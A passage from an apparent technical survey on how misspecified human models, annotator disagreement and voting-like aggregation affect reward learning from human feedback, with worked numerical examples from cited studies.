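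Even a small error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a worse policy. Suppose an office worker can send a draft at once or check it first and send it afterwards. An algorithm assumes that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much to the worker, but the true rate is 91%. Consider an altered reward function that adds 90 points for starting the check and takes away 100 at the next step. At the assumed rate, the change is worth 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0 and wouldn't affect the worker's behaviour, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two reward functions and may return the altered one. At the true rate, the change is worth 90 − 91 = −1, so a policy trained on the altered function will skip the check even when checking is better by less than 1 point. Larger bonuses and penalties in the same ratio would do more damage, so no error in the rate is small enough to be safe in every case.

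A wrong model of the environment has a similar effect. On an icy floor, someone who steers right might slide straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal chance. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so behaviour on ice cannot distinguish them. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first rewards walking right and the second penalises it.

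Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large these failures can be. Their scale runs from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions score about 0.5. They prove that if the discount rate or the model of the environment is wrong by any amount, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. For example, if a slight preference for A means choosing A 51% of the time and a slight preference for B means choosing A 49% of the time, a small error in the observed percentages can reverse the inferred preference.

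### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report an alarming result and a reassuring one. They measure the error in a model of human behaviour as the KL divergence between what people do and what the model predicts. For the alarming result, they show by construction that, for any set of observations in which people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its largest possible value.

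In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an algorithm has to infer which end of the range the person likes. The person likes 0 and behaves as the model predicts, except for wildly overvaluing a narrow interval of numbers next to 1. If the only observation falls in that interval, the algorithm wrongly infers that the person likes 1. The interval can be so narrow that it hardly affects the person's overall behaviour. But the error requires the deviation to occur exactly where the data are, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

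Their reassuring result is a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between real and predicted behaviour

The averages cover the situations people actually encounter and the datasets they might produce. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in probabilities. Halving the errors in the predicted probabilities therefore about halves the largest possible distance between the inferred and true rewards.

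The limit holds if exactly one setting of the reward fits the behaviour best, and if the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward setting, bends downwards everywhere by at least the amount c. The second condition means roughly that if an action becomes less likely as some reward grows, it can't become more likely again as that reward grows further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never makes them switch to vanilla.

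The bending condition is plausible for simple choices but can fail when people plan ahead. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A logistic choice between two responses does bend the right way, but sometimes only slightly. The bend equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of the choice. It falls from 0.25 at an even split to 0.045 when the scores are 3 points apart, which makes the limit more than five times looser.

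The condition that there is a single best fit is harder to defend. Skalse and Abate object that it fails in most real cases, and it certainly fails for the weights of a neural network, since many different settings produce identical scores. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward settings, because doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that someone who relies on the limit when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

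### What happened in experiments

Errors in experiments have been smaller than in the worst cases. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing a small grid with lava, a nearby stopping point worth 1 point and a goal worth 3. On this grid, 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. An algorithm had to infer what the goal was worth. Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small biases caused small errors in the inferred reward, and the error rose gradually as the bias grew.

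Hong and colleagues then tested Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the algorithm infers the pad's position from how the player flies. Simulated players who misjudged their engines or were still learning the game produced the same gradual pattern. Ten real people also played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed they were experts put the pad in the wrong place. The error fell steadily as the researchers moved the assumed behaviour step by step from expert play towards a computer imitation of the ten players.

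This is the best evidence here from real people, partly because the experimenters placed the pad themselves and so knew the right answer. But the test was favourable, because the algorithm had only one number to infer and each improved model of the players blended in more of the right one. Researchers who refine a model of human error by guesswork can't count on every change bringing it closer to the truth.

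The short-sighted simulations are consistent with the theorem about discount rates, because the theorem depends on a reward function that can contain large bonuses and penalties that cancel out, and in the grid only the value of the goal could vary. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove their counterexamples, provided that the true reward is still allowed. Their theorems show that more data alone cannot make a flexible method safe, while the experiments suggest that ordinary biases do limited damage when there is little left to infer. Reward models are flexible, since a neural network can represent a vast range of reward functions, and nobody has shown that training steers it away from the bad ones.

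Larger biases can cause serious errors in the inferred rewards, even in simple settings. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control in small random environments, a grid and a driving task. When an algorithm inferred these people's rewards by assuming they were Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In the grid, for instance, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away to enter their plans. The algorithm assumes that the person considered both, and infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good.

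Chan and colleagues also found that a rough correction can help a lot. In many cases, an algorithm that was given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It could do better even when it treated one form of short-sightedness (planning only a few steps ahead) as another (discounting the future too steeply).

When the algorithm knew the bias exactly, some biased people revealed more about their preferences than rational ones did. In the driving task, drivers who planned far ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferred speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only a few steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed and swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Inconsistent choices can also be informative. A perfectly rational annotator always picks the better response,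 whether it is slightly or vastly better, so only imperfect choices show the size of the gap. However, all of these results come from simulations, and nobody knows a real annotator's biases exactly.

### Options that the person never considered

An algorithm can also misread a sound choice if it is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a supermarket that stocks two packs of peanuts. One has flashy packaging and a high price. The other is plain and cheaper, and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

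For example, suppose the robot starts out undecided between a thrifty shopper, who values the plain pack 2 points more, and a showy shopper, who values the flashy pack 2 points more. If β is 1 and both packs are in view, the thrifty shopper buys the flashy pack 12% of the time and the showy shopper 88%. A robot that assumes both packs were in view is therefore 88% sure that the shopper is showy after one flashy purchase, and 99.8% sure after three. But a shopper who sees only the flashy pack will buy it whether thrifty or showy, so more purchases make the robot more confident without giving it any evidence.

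In this example the robot assumed too many options, but assuming the wrong ones can be worse. Let the shopper now notice the flashy pack and a luxury tin, which costs even more and contains even fewer peanuts. To the thrifty shopper the plain pack, the flashy pack and the tin are worth 2, 0 and −2, and to the showy shopper −2, 0 and 2. The shopper again buys the flashy pack. What the robot should conclude depends on which options it thinks were available:

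| Options the robot assumes | Its belief that the shopper is thrifty |
|---|---|
| Flashy pack and tin (correct) | 88% |
| All three | 50% |
| Flashy pack and plain pack | 12% |

Adding the plain pack to the true options cancels the evidence. Replacing the tin with the plain pack reverses the evidence, because the shopper's choice then looks like the worst available.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated people on grids with lava. They measured how much reward a robot lost compared with one that knew the person's true options. When the person did not have the best option, robots that assumed too many options lost 0.23 on average, while robots that added some options and missed others lost 2.06. Much of that 2.06 came from a few large losses, the largest of which was 24.7, and the median loss was zero for every kind of error. When the person's true options and the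 robot's assumed options both included the best one, robots that assumed too few options lost 0.04 on average and those that assumed too many gained 0.04, both tiny relative to the spread of the results.

They conclude that it is safer to err towards assuming too many options, because a longer list is more likely to include the alternatives that the person rejected. Including those alternatives keeps the robot from inferring the opposite of what the person prefers. The original supermarket example is an exception, since a shopper who noticed only one pack rejected nothing. Where that is a real possibility, it would be better to give the choice little weight than to lengthen the list.

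### How much of this applies to comparisons of text

Comparisons avoid several of these problems. The developer knows which two responses the annotator saw, and an annotator who picks the less bad of two poor answers is correctly recorded as preferring it, not as liking it. A single response also involves no sequence of actions, so the theorems about discount rates and models of the environment have little direct bearing on it. They matter more when annotators compare long conversations or an AI agent's work over many steps, because their judgments then depend on how they weigh early steps against late ones and what they expect each step to lead to.

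Errors about the available options also occur with other kinds of feedback. A user who clicks thumbs-up on an answer usually hasn't seen an alternative. An annotator who properly reads only one of two responses is much like the shopper with the peanuts.

Limited attention is a problem even when both responses are on the screen. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that if annotators' attention is equally limited in every comparison, the reward is only rescaled, as it is with a wrong β. If their attention varies between comparisons, their choices may not fit any single set of scores.

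Uneven attention can even give the wrong response the highest score. Suppose A is a long, excellent answer, B a short, decent one, and C a short, poor one. Annotators compare B and C carefully, and B wins 95% of the time. They skim comparisons involving A because it is long, so A beats each of the others only 55% of the time. The better response wins a majority in every pair, but if the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.33 for B, 0.89 for A and 0 for C. The guarantee that Skalse and Abate prove for people who usually choose the best option doesn't cover this case, because it requires behaviour that some set of scores could have produced.

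A bias that most annotators share is even more harmful, because most of them then prefer the worse response. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the well-known example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of concern about discrimination. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller. If annotators judge answers to such questions by the same intuition, a reward model will learn to score the fallacious answer higher.

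Horter and colleagues tested this on a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Before training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. This fell to about 1.7% after training against a reward model with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0.

No choice of β could have corrected the bias. If three in four votes favour the biased answer, the fitted gap in its favour is ln 3 / β, which is 1.1 when β is 1 and 11 when β is 0.1. β therefore affects the size of the gap but not its sign. Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β leaves the order intact also implies that a uniform β can't correct an order that is already wrong.

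Using a separate β for each comparison did help. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability that a choice reflected a bias, and lowered β where that probability was high. With three biased choices for every sound one, the score favours the sound answer once the sound choice has more than three times the β of a biased one. The trained model then gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time. The gain depended on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the 4 on which it did little better than chance, the difference was at most 1 point.

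This method is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the judging model supplies the normative assumption. A theorem of probability supports overruling the majority on the Linda question, but no such theorem exists for preferences about tone or politics. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They also chose the three-to-one ratio, so the experiment shows how a shared bias would affect a reward model, but not how often real annotators have one.

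## Treating disagreement as noise

Horter and colleagues gave less weight to choices that a language model judged to be biased. Developers more often use a simpler method, asking several annotators about the same pair of responses, keeping the majority's choice and discarding the other votes as errors. This works well when there is a right answer and annotators make independent mistakes about it. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. But the method also discards the votes of annotators who understood the question and preferred the other response.

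Majority voting also makes people look surer than they are. When 73% of annotators pick the polite letter of complaint, the fitted gap between the two drafts is 1.0. If the developer asks three annotators at a time and records only the majority's choice, the polite draft wins 82% of the labels and the gap grows to 1.5. With five annotators, it grows to 1.9. Widening the gaps has the same effect in training as loosening the KL limit.

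Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined the datasets MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes. In the MultiPref sample, length was an issue in 38% of pairs, an ambiguous request in 20%, and errors in a response in 14%. The HelpSteer2 figures were 44%, 22% and 24%. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long and the other 53. People can reasonably disagree about which response is better. But reading the responses can't show whether these annotators have firm views about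 length or would choose differently if asked again.

### Three ways to get a 50–50 split

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two necklace answers, and 50 pick each. As with the letter of complaint, everyone may be wavering, or there may be two firm camps. The annotators may also have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice.

If nobody has a preference, either answer will do. If users fall into two camps, any fixed choice gives half of them an answer they firmly dislike, and a chatbot that adapts to the user would do better. Wavering is harder to interpret. It may mean that the answers are about equally good, but annotators will also split evenly when they can't tell which of two drug doses is correct, and that choice matters a great deal.

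Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, define three quantities that separate these cases. Count a preference for the long answer as +1, a preference for the short one as −1, and no strict preference as 0. Let m be one person's average over many askings. Then, for a given pair of responses:

- the average preference, μ, is the mean of m across people;
- the lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across people;
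- the no-preference share, α, is how often people have no strict preference, averaged across everyone.

Suppose the form forces a choice, and people without a preference pick either answer with equal probability. The share who pick the long answer is then (1 + μ)/2, which depends on neither τ nor α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the same votes are compatible with every combination of τ and α that satisfies α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For an even split, μ is 0, so anywhere from none to all of the annotators could lack a preference. If two explanations imply the same μ, no test on anonymous forced choices can reliably distinguish them, however many votes the developer collects.

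### Asking the same person twice

Some of the missing information comes from putting the same question to the same person again. Code each forced choice as +1 or −1 and multiply two choices together. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so its average is 1 − 2D, where D is the chance that they differ. This gives

D = (1 − average product) / 2

For two people picked at random, the choices are independent and the average product is μ². For one person asked twice, it is that person's m², and the average of m² across people is μ² + τ, by the definition of variance. Therefore

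- D between different people = (1 − μ²)/2
- D within the same person = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

Subtracting the second from the first leaves τ/2. Disagreement between people, minus people's disagreement with themselves, is half the lasting disagreement.

| Reason for the 50–50 split | μ | τ | α | Two people differ | One person differs from their earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is wavering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
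| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Repeating the questions identifies the two camps, but it can't distinguish wavering from having no preference. The form needs a "no preference" option to do that, because everyone without a preference would choose it and nobody else would.

Less extreme cases need both kinds of evidence. In the letter example, with its 73–27 split, two random people differ 39% of the time. Suppose people asked twice contradict themselves 27% of the time. The difference of about 12 percentage points gives a τ of about 0.25. One explanation is that roughly one person in ten always wants the blunt draft, and everyone else picks the polite one about 82% of the time. Another is that 46 people in 100 always want the polite draft and the other 54 don't care. Both explanations produce the same votes and the same rate of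 self-contradiction, but in the second, nobody prefers the blunt draft, so a developer who relied on repeats alone might try to accommodate a minority that doesn't exist.

The rule assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their underlying views. Annotators who remember their first answer will contradict themselves too rarely, which makes the lasting disagreement look larger than it is. The rule also assumes that people without a preference choose at random. If they tend to click on the longer answer, the votes will show a preference for length that nobody has.

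Measuring τ for a single pair also takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues give a guarantee for correctly sorting comparisons by whether τ and α exceed chosen thresholds. When the true values lie 0.1 from the thresholds, guaranteeing this with 95% confidence requires more than 15,000 repeats of one comparison. The bound is cautious, and their simulations needed far fewer repeats in easier cases, but estimating the average τ over a whole category of prompts is more practical. The rule allows this because the average difference between the two disagreement rates is half the average τ.

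### Answers from people with no settled view

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that barely correlated. They sort annotators' responses into four types:

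- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. An annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.
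- A **measurement artifact** comes from a failure of the task, such as an annotator not reading the response. A reply that merely repeated the user's words got 1 and then 47.
- A **genuine preference** stays fairly stable over time and across wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do.

Constructed preferences still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. The danger is a cue that sways everyone in the same direction. Annotators who all see the same alarming word may agree with each other and give the same answers when asked again, so a developer would have to vary the wording to expose the problem.

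Ghafouri and colleagues tested for both kinds of inconsistency in existing data. The first dataset, PRISM, contains chatbot ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical content, and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of them. However, only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same response to the same prompt, and people may have good reasons to score different responses differently.

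In 44 of those cases the response also came from the same model. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, including all 18 that involved greetings and similar small talk, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One criterion for the non-attitude label was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which limits what the small-talk result shows. The 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' answers.

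The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so the amount of disagreement is not typical of ordinary requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording. Ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

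Wording mattered much less when the content was plainly harmless. For two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% for the reactor prompts. But the average ratings of the reactor prompts also differed by 15 points, so some annotators may have seen a real difference between requests that the researchers treated as the same.

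### Whether filtering removes noise or people

An obvious remedy for noisy ratings is to drop the least consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing this in PluriHarms reverses the majority's harmfulness verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points.

The effects in their detailed results are smaller. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five people, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the larger figure comes from.

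A more serious problem is that this test measures consistency without repeating questions. It divides the variance of an annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of the same person's ratings of random sets of prompts. A low ratio counts as consistent, and a ratio near 1 counts as no better than random.

In a set of prompts about self-harm and software, half the prompts on each theme might be safe and half dangerous. An annotator who judges by topic, giving every self-harm prompt 90 and every software prompt 20, has a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. An annotator who judges by danger, giving safe prompts 10 and dangerous ones 90 on both themes, has a ratio of about 1, even if they would give exactly the same ratings next week. The filter would remove the second annotator, who distinguished safe prompts from dangerous ones.

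Filtering out inconsistent annotators could also remove a real minority. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, income, politics, religion and other traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so the filter doesn't appear to single out a demographic group. But the less consistent annotators were more permissive (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Some may have been careless and others may firmly believe that chatbots should answer most questions, but the consistency measure can't distinguish them. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, which suggests that permissiveness is partly a matter of outlook, although traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

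Asking annotators the same question twice would make a fairer filter. It would distinguish an annotator with a minority view, who rates a prompt 10 both times when most people rate it 80, from one with no settled view, who rates it 10 and then 80. Even then, it may be better to discount particular answers than to remove people. In PluriHarms, consistency varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, so someone with no stable opinion on one subject could be reliable on another. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether any such filter produces a better reward model.

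### Disagreement among experts

If disagreement came mainly from ignorance or carelessness, hiring experts would reduce it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. After practising together for 90 minutes with a detailed rubric, the psychiatrists used it to score each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

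Only about 27% of the variation in the three raters' scores reflected differences between the responses. The figure ranged from 9% to 30% for individual qualities, below the 40% that researchers usually treat as the minimum. Disagreement was greatest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where scores lay about 0.6 points from the raters' average. It was smallest for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.46 points.

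The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a chatbot was clear about its limits. One of them gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this measure. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Random inconsistency wouldn't produce such a regular pattern. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which neither of them would have given.

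Three psychiatrists can show that experts disagree in this way, but not how often. The low figures also overstate the problem for reward models that learn from comparisons, because a rater who always scores one point lower than another would still rank the responses in the same order. But the psychiatrists differed in more than strictness. The correlation between scores for empathy and scores for clarity about limits was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.40 for another.

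Some of this disagreement is about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. All three could pass every consistency test, so asking them repeatedly would make their different readings look like lasting disagreement. A more precise question would help. For example, psychiatrists could easily agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI. They might still disagree about whether it should say so, and the developer would then have to settle that openly instead of averaging their answers.

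### What reward models do with contested responses

Reward models often strongly favour one of two responses that annotators disagree about, though they could reflect the disagreement by giving both similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on pooled HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5. It scored the two responses 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points apart where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded almost as much for taking a side when annotators strongly disagree as when they agree.

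In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The two correlated substantially less for responses that people disagreed about, and also for responses of similar quality.

Even a perfect reward model might do worse on this test when responses are close in quality. Their average ratings differ little, so random error in the 25 ratings hides more of the real difference. The lower correlation is still a warning for developers who train on these scores.

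Developers can train a model to predict how annotators split. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) rewards language-model judges with 1 − (p − y)², where p is the judge's probability that response B wins, and y is 1 if the annotator picked B and 0 otherwise. If 73% of people prefer B, a judge that outputs 0.73 gets an average reward of 0.80, while one that outputs 1 gets 0.73. The judge therefore maximizes its average reward by outputting the true split, even if each comparison has only one vote.

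Training on one vote for each of 50,000 comparisons gave more accurate predictions than training on ten votes for each of 5,000, although the training methods also differed. The votes came from a language model playing various characters, so the experiment doesn't establish how well this works with people. Even when a judge correctly predicts a 50–50 split, the prediction doesn't show which of the three explanations is true.

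### When averaging is justified, and what to collect otherwise

Averaging is reasonable when annotators understand the question the same way, have stable views about it, and can express those views on the form. Ghafouri and colleagues think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response meet these conditions. The remaining disagreement is then mostly random error, which more votes will reduce. The conditions are least likely to hold for political neutrality, emotional support, borderline harm and matters of taste.

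Forms that force a choice can create disagreement where there is little. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses won a majority's approval. This is weaker evidence of shared views than it appears, because participants approved 65% of all responses, and approvals scattered at random at that rate would produce about the same result. But it does show that people often accept several answers when the form lets them. (They may still prefer one of the answers they accept.)

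A "no preference" option should distinguish between reasons for not choosing. "Both are equally good" is a tie, "I can't judge this" calls for a better-informed annotator, and "it depends on what the user meant" suggests that the chatbot should ask the user a question.

Repeating questions can be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in a later session or at least 20 items apart. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. If people contradict themselves 20% of the time, 500 repeats would measure that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to describe the whole dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator for judging individuals, but that seems enough only to spot people who answer at random. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true rate is 20% could easily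 have a measured rate anywhere from 5% to 40%.

The developer also needs at least two people to judge some of the same pairs, or there is no disagreement between people to compare with. A sensible design would collect single votes on most comparisons and use a smaller set, with several annotators, repeats and a "no preference" option, to find out why annotators disagree. More votes or better-informed annotators may help if people are mostly wavering, but if there are groups that consistently disagree, more votes will only measure the groups' sizes more precisely.

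## Fitting one score to many people, or one to each group

If groups of people consistently disagree, fitting one reward model to all their choices works like an election. The fitting procedure determines whose preferences win, by a voting rule that the developer probably didn't choose.

### The voting rule in a pooled reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if a developer has unlimited data and compares every pair of responses equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over its rivals.

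*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at the best fit, a response that wins more often must have a higher score. A response's predicted share of wins rises with its score, and this predicted share must equal the actual share, because otherwise raising or lowering the score would improve the fit.

For example, suppose 55% of people rank a long summary of a report first, a medium one second and a short one last. The other 45% rank the medium one first, the short one second and the long one last. Everyone chooses in line with their ranking.

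| Summary | Wins against long | Wins against medium | Wins against short | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Medium | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Short | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The medium summary gets the highest score, although 55% of people prefer the long one. Borda count favours responses that few people strongly object to, and nobody ranks the medium summary last. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that Borda count favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

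Routine decisions about the data can change which response comes first. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues explain that the scores then depend instead on how many rivals a response beats by a majority. The long summary beats both of its rivals, so it now comes first.

The share of short summaries in the data also affects which summary scores highest. If short summaries make up more than 10% of the responses that annotators compare, the medium summary scores highest, and if they make up less, the long one does. Scores are also this sensitive when preferences go in a circle, but the preferences here don't. A chatbot that writes many near-identical short summaries could move the top score from the long summary to the medium one.

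Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, checked how often this could happen with real opinions. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treated the answer options as competing responses, and estimated how much respondents valued each one. Changing the mix of options in the comparisons changed the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the mix was enough. The problem is therefore not confined to invented examples, although survey options are not chatbot responses and the researchers had to infer the values.

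### Why annotators might misreport

Borda count gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. In the summary example, the 55% who like the long summary could claim to prefer the short one to the medium one. The medium summary's Borda count would fall from 72.5% to 45%, and the short one's would rise to 50%. The long summary would stay at 55% and win.

This takes some knowledge of how other people will vote, and a stake in the result. A paid annotator who sees two anonymous responses usually has neither. The risk is greater when the feedback comes from the public, since a company or a campaign group could organise its supporters to mark down answers that compete with the one it wants.

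*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions one remedy, the Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately strategyproof, meaning annotators can gain little by misreporting. A median hardly moves when one person exaggerates. But taking a median across annotators requires a record of who gave each label, which many datasets lack.

### When the pooled order matches the average benefit

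A developer might reasonably want the response that benefits users most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model ranks responses by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response (with a mild condition on the distribution's shape). This assumption is plausible if disagreement is mostly random error, but it fails when one response matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

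Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the students who rate its answers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A single reward model fitted to all the ratings therefore scores answers higher when they leave the grant out. This spares most students a slight annoyance, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

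The numbers in a similar case show what goes wrong. Let two groups of users value responses A and B on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | 60% of users | 40% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |

B is much better on average. Suppose each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with choice sharpness β. At β = 5, the larger group, which slightly prefers A, chooses it 62% of the time, while the smaller group almost always chooses B. A wins 38% of all comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores B higher. At β = 50, the larger group chooses A 99% of the time. A wins 60% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores the worse response higher. The model's ranking switches at a β of about 16.

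More reliable annotators make the result worse, because only imperfect choices show how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when people choose perfectly, no method can always use anonymous comparisons to rank options by average benefit, however many comparisons it has. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any smooth relation between value and choice probability, including Bradley–Terry.

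The average may not be the right target. It counts a benefit of 1 to one person as equal to a benefit of 1 to another, which comparisons cannot establish, and it can favour a small group with extreme wishes. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to such a group could be dangerous, and Borda count gives extreme values less weight. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse values, and the last third value only the medium one, at 1. The pooled score ranks the medium summary first, though its average value is 1 and the others average 1.33. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but a developer who cares about fairness might prefer the medium summary because everyone gets some value from it, while each of the others is worth nothing to two thirds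 of users.

### How much benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the trained policy's average benefit. A perfect policy has a distortion of 1. In the example above, a policy that always gives A has a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or 1.94. They look for the worst distortion a training method can produce in any population, assuming that each user gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and follows Bradley–Terry with the same β.

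Some loss is unavoidable. If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

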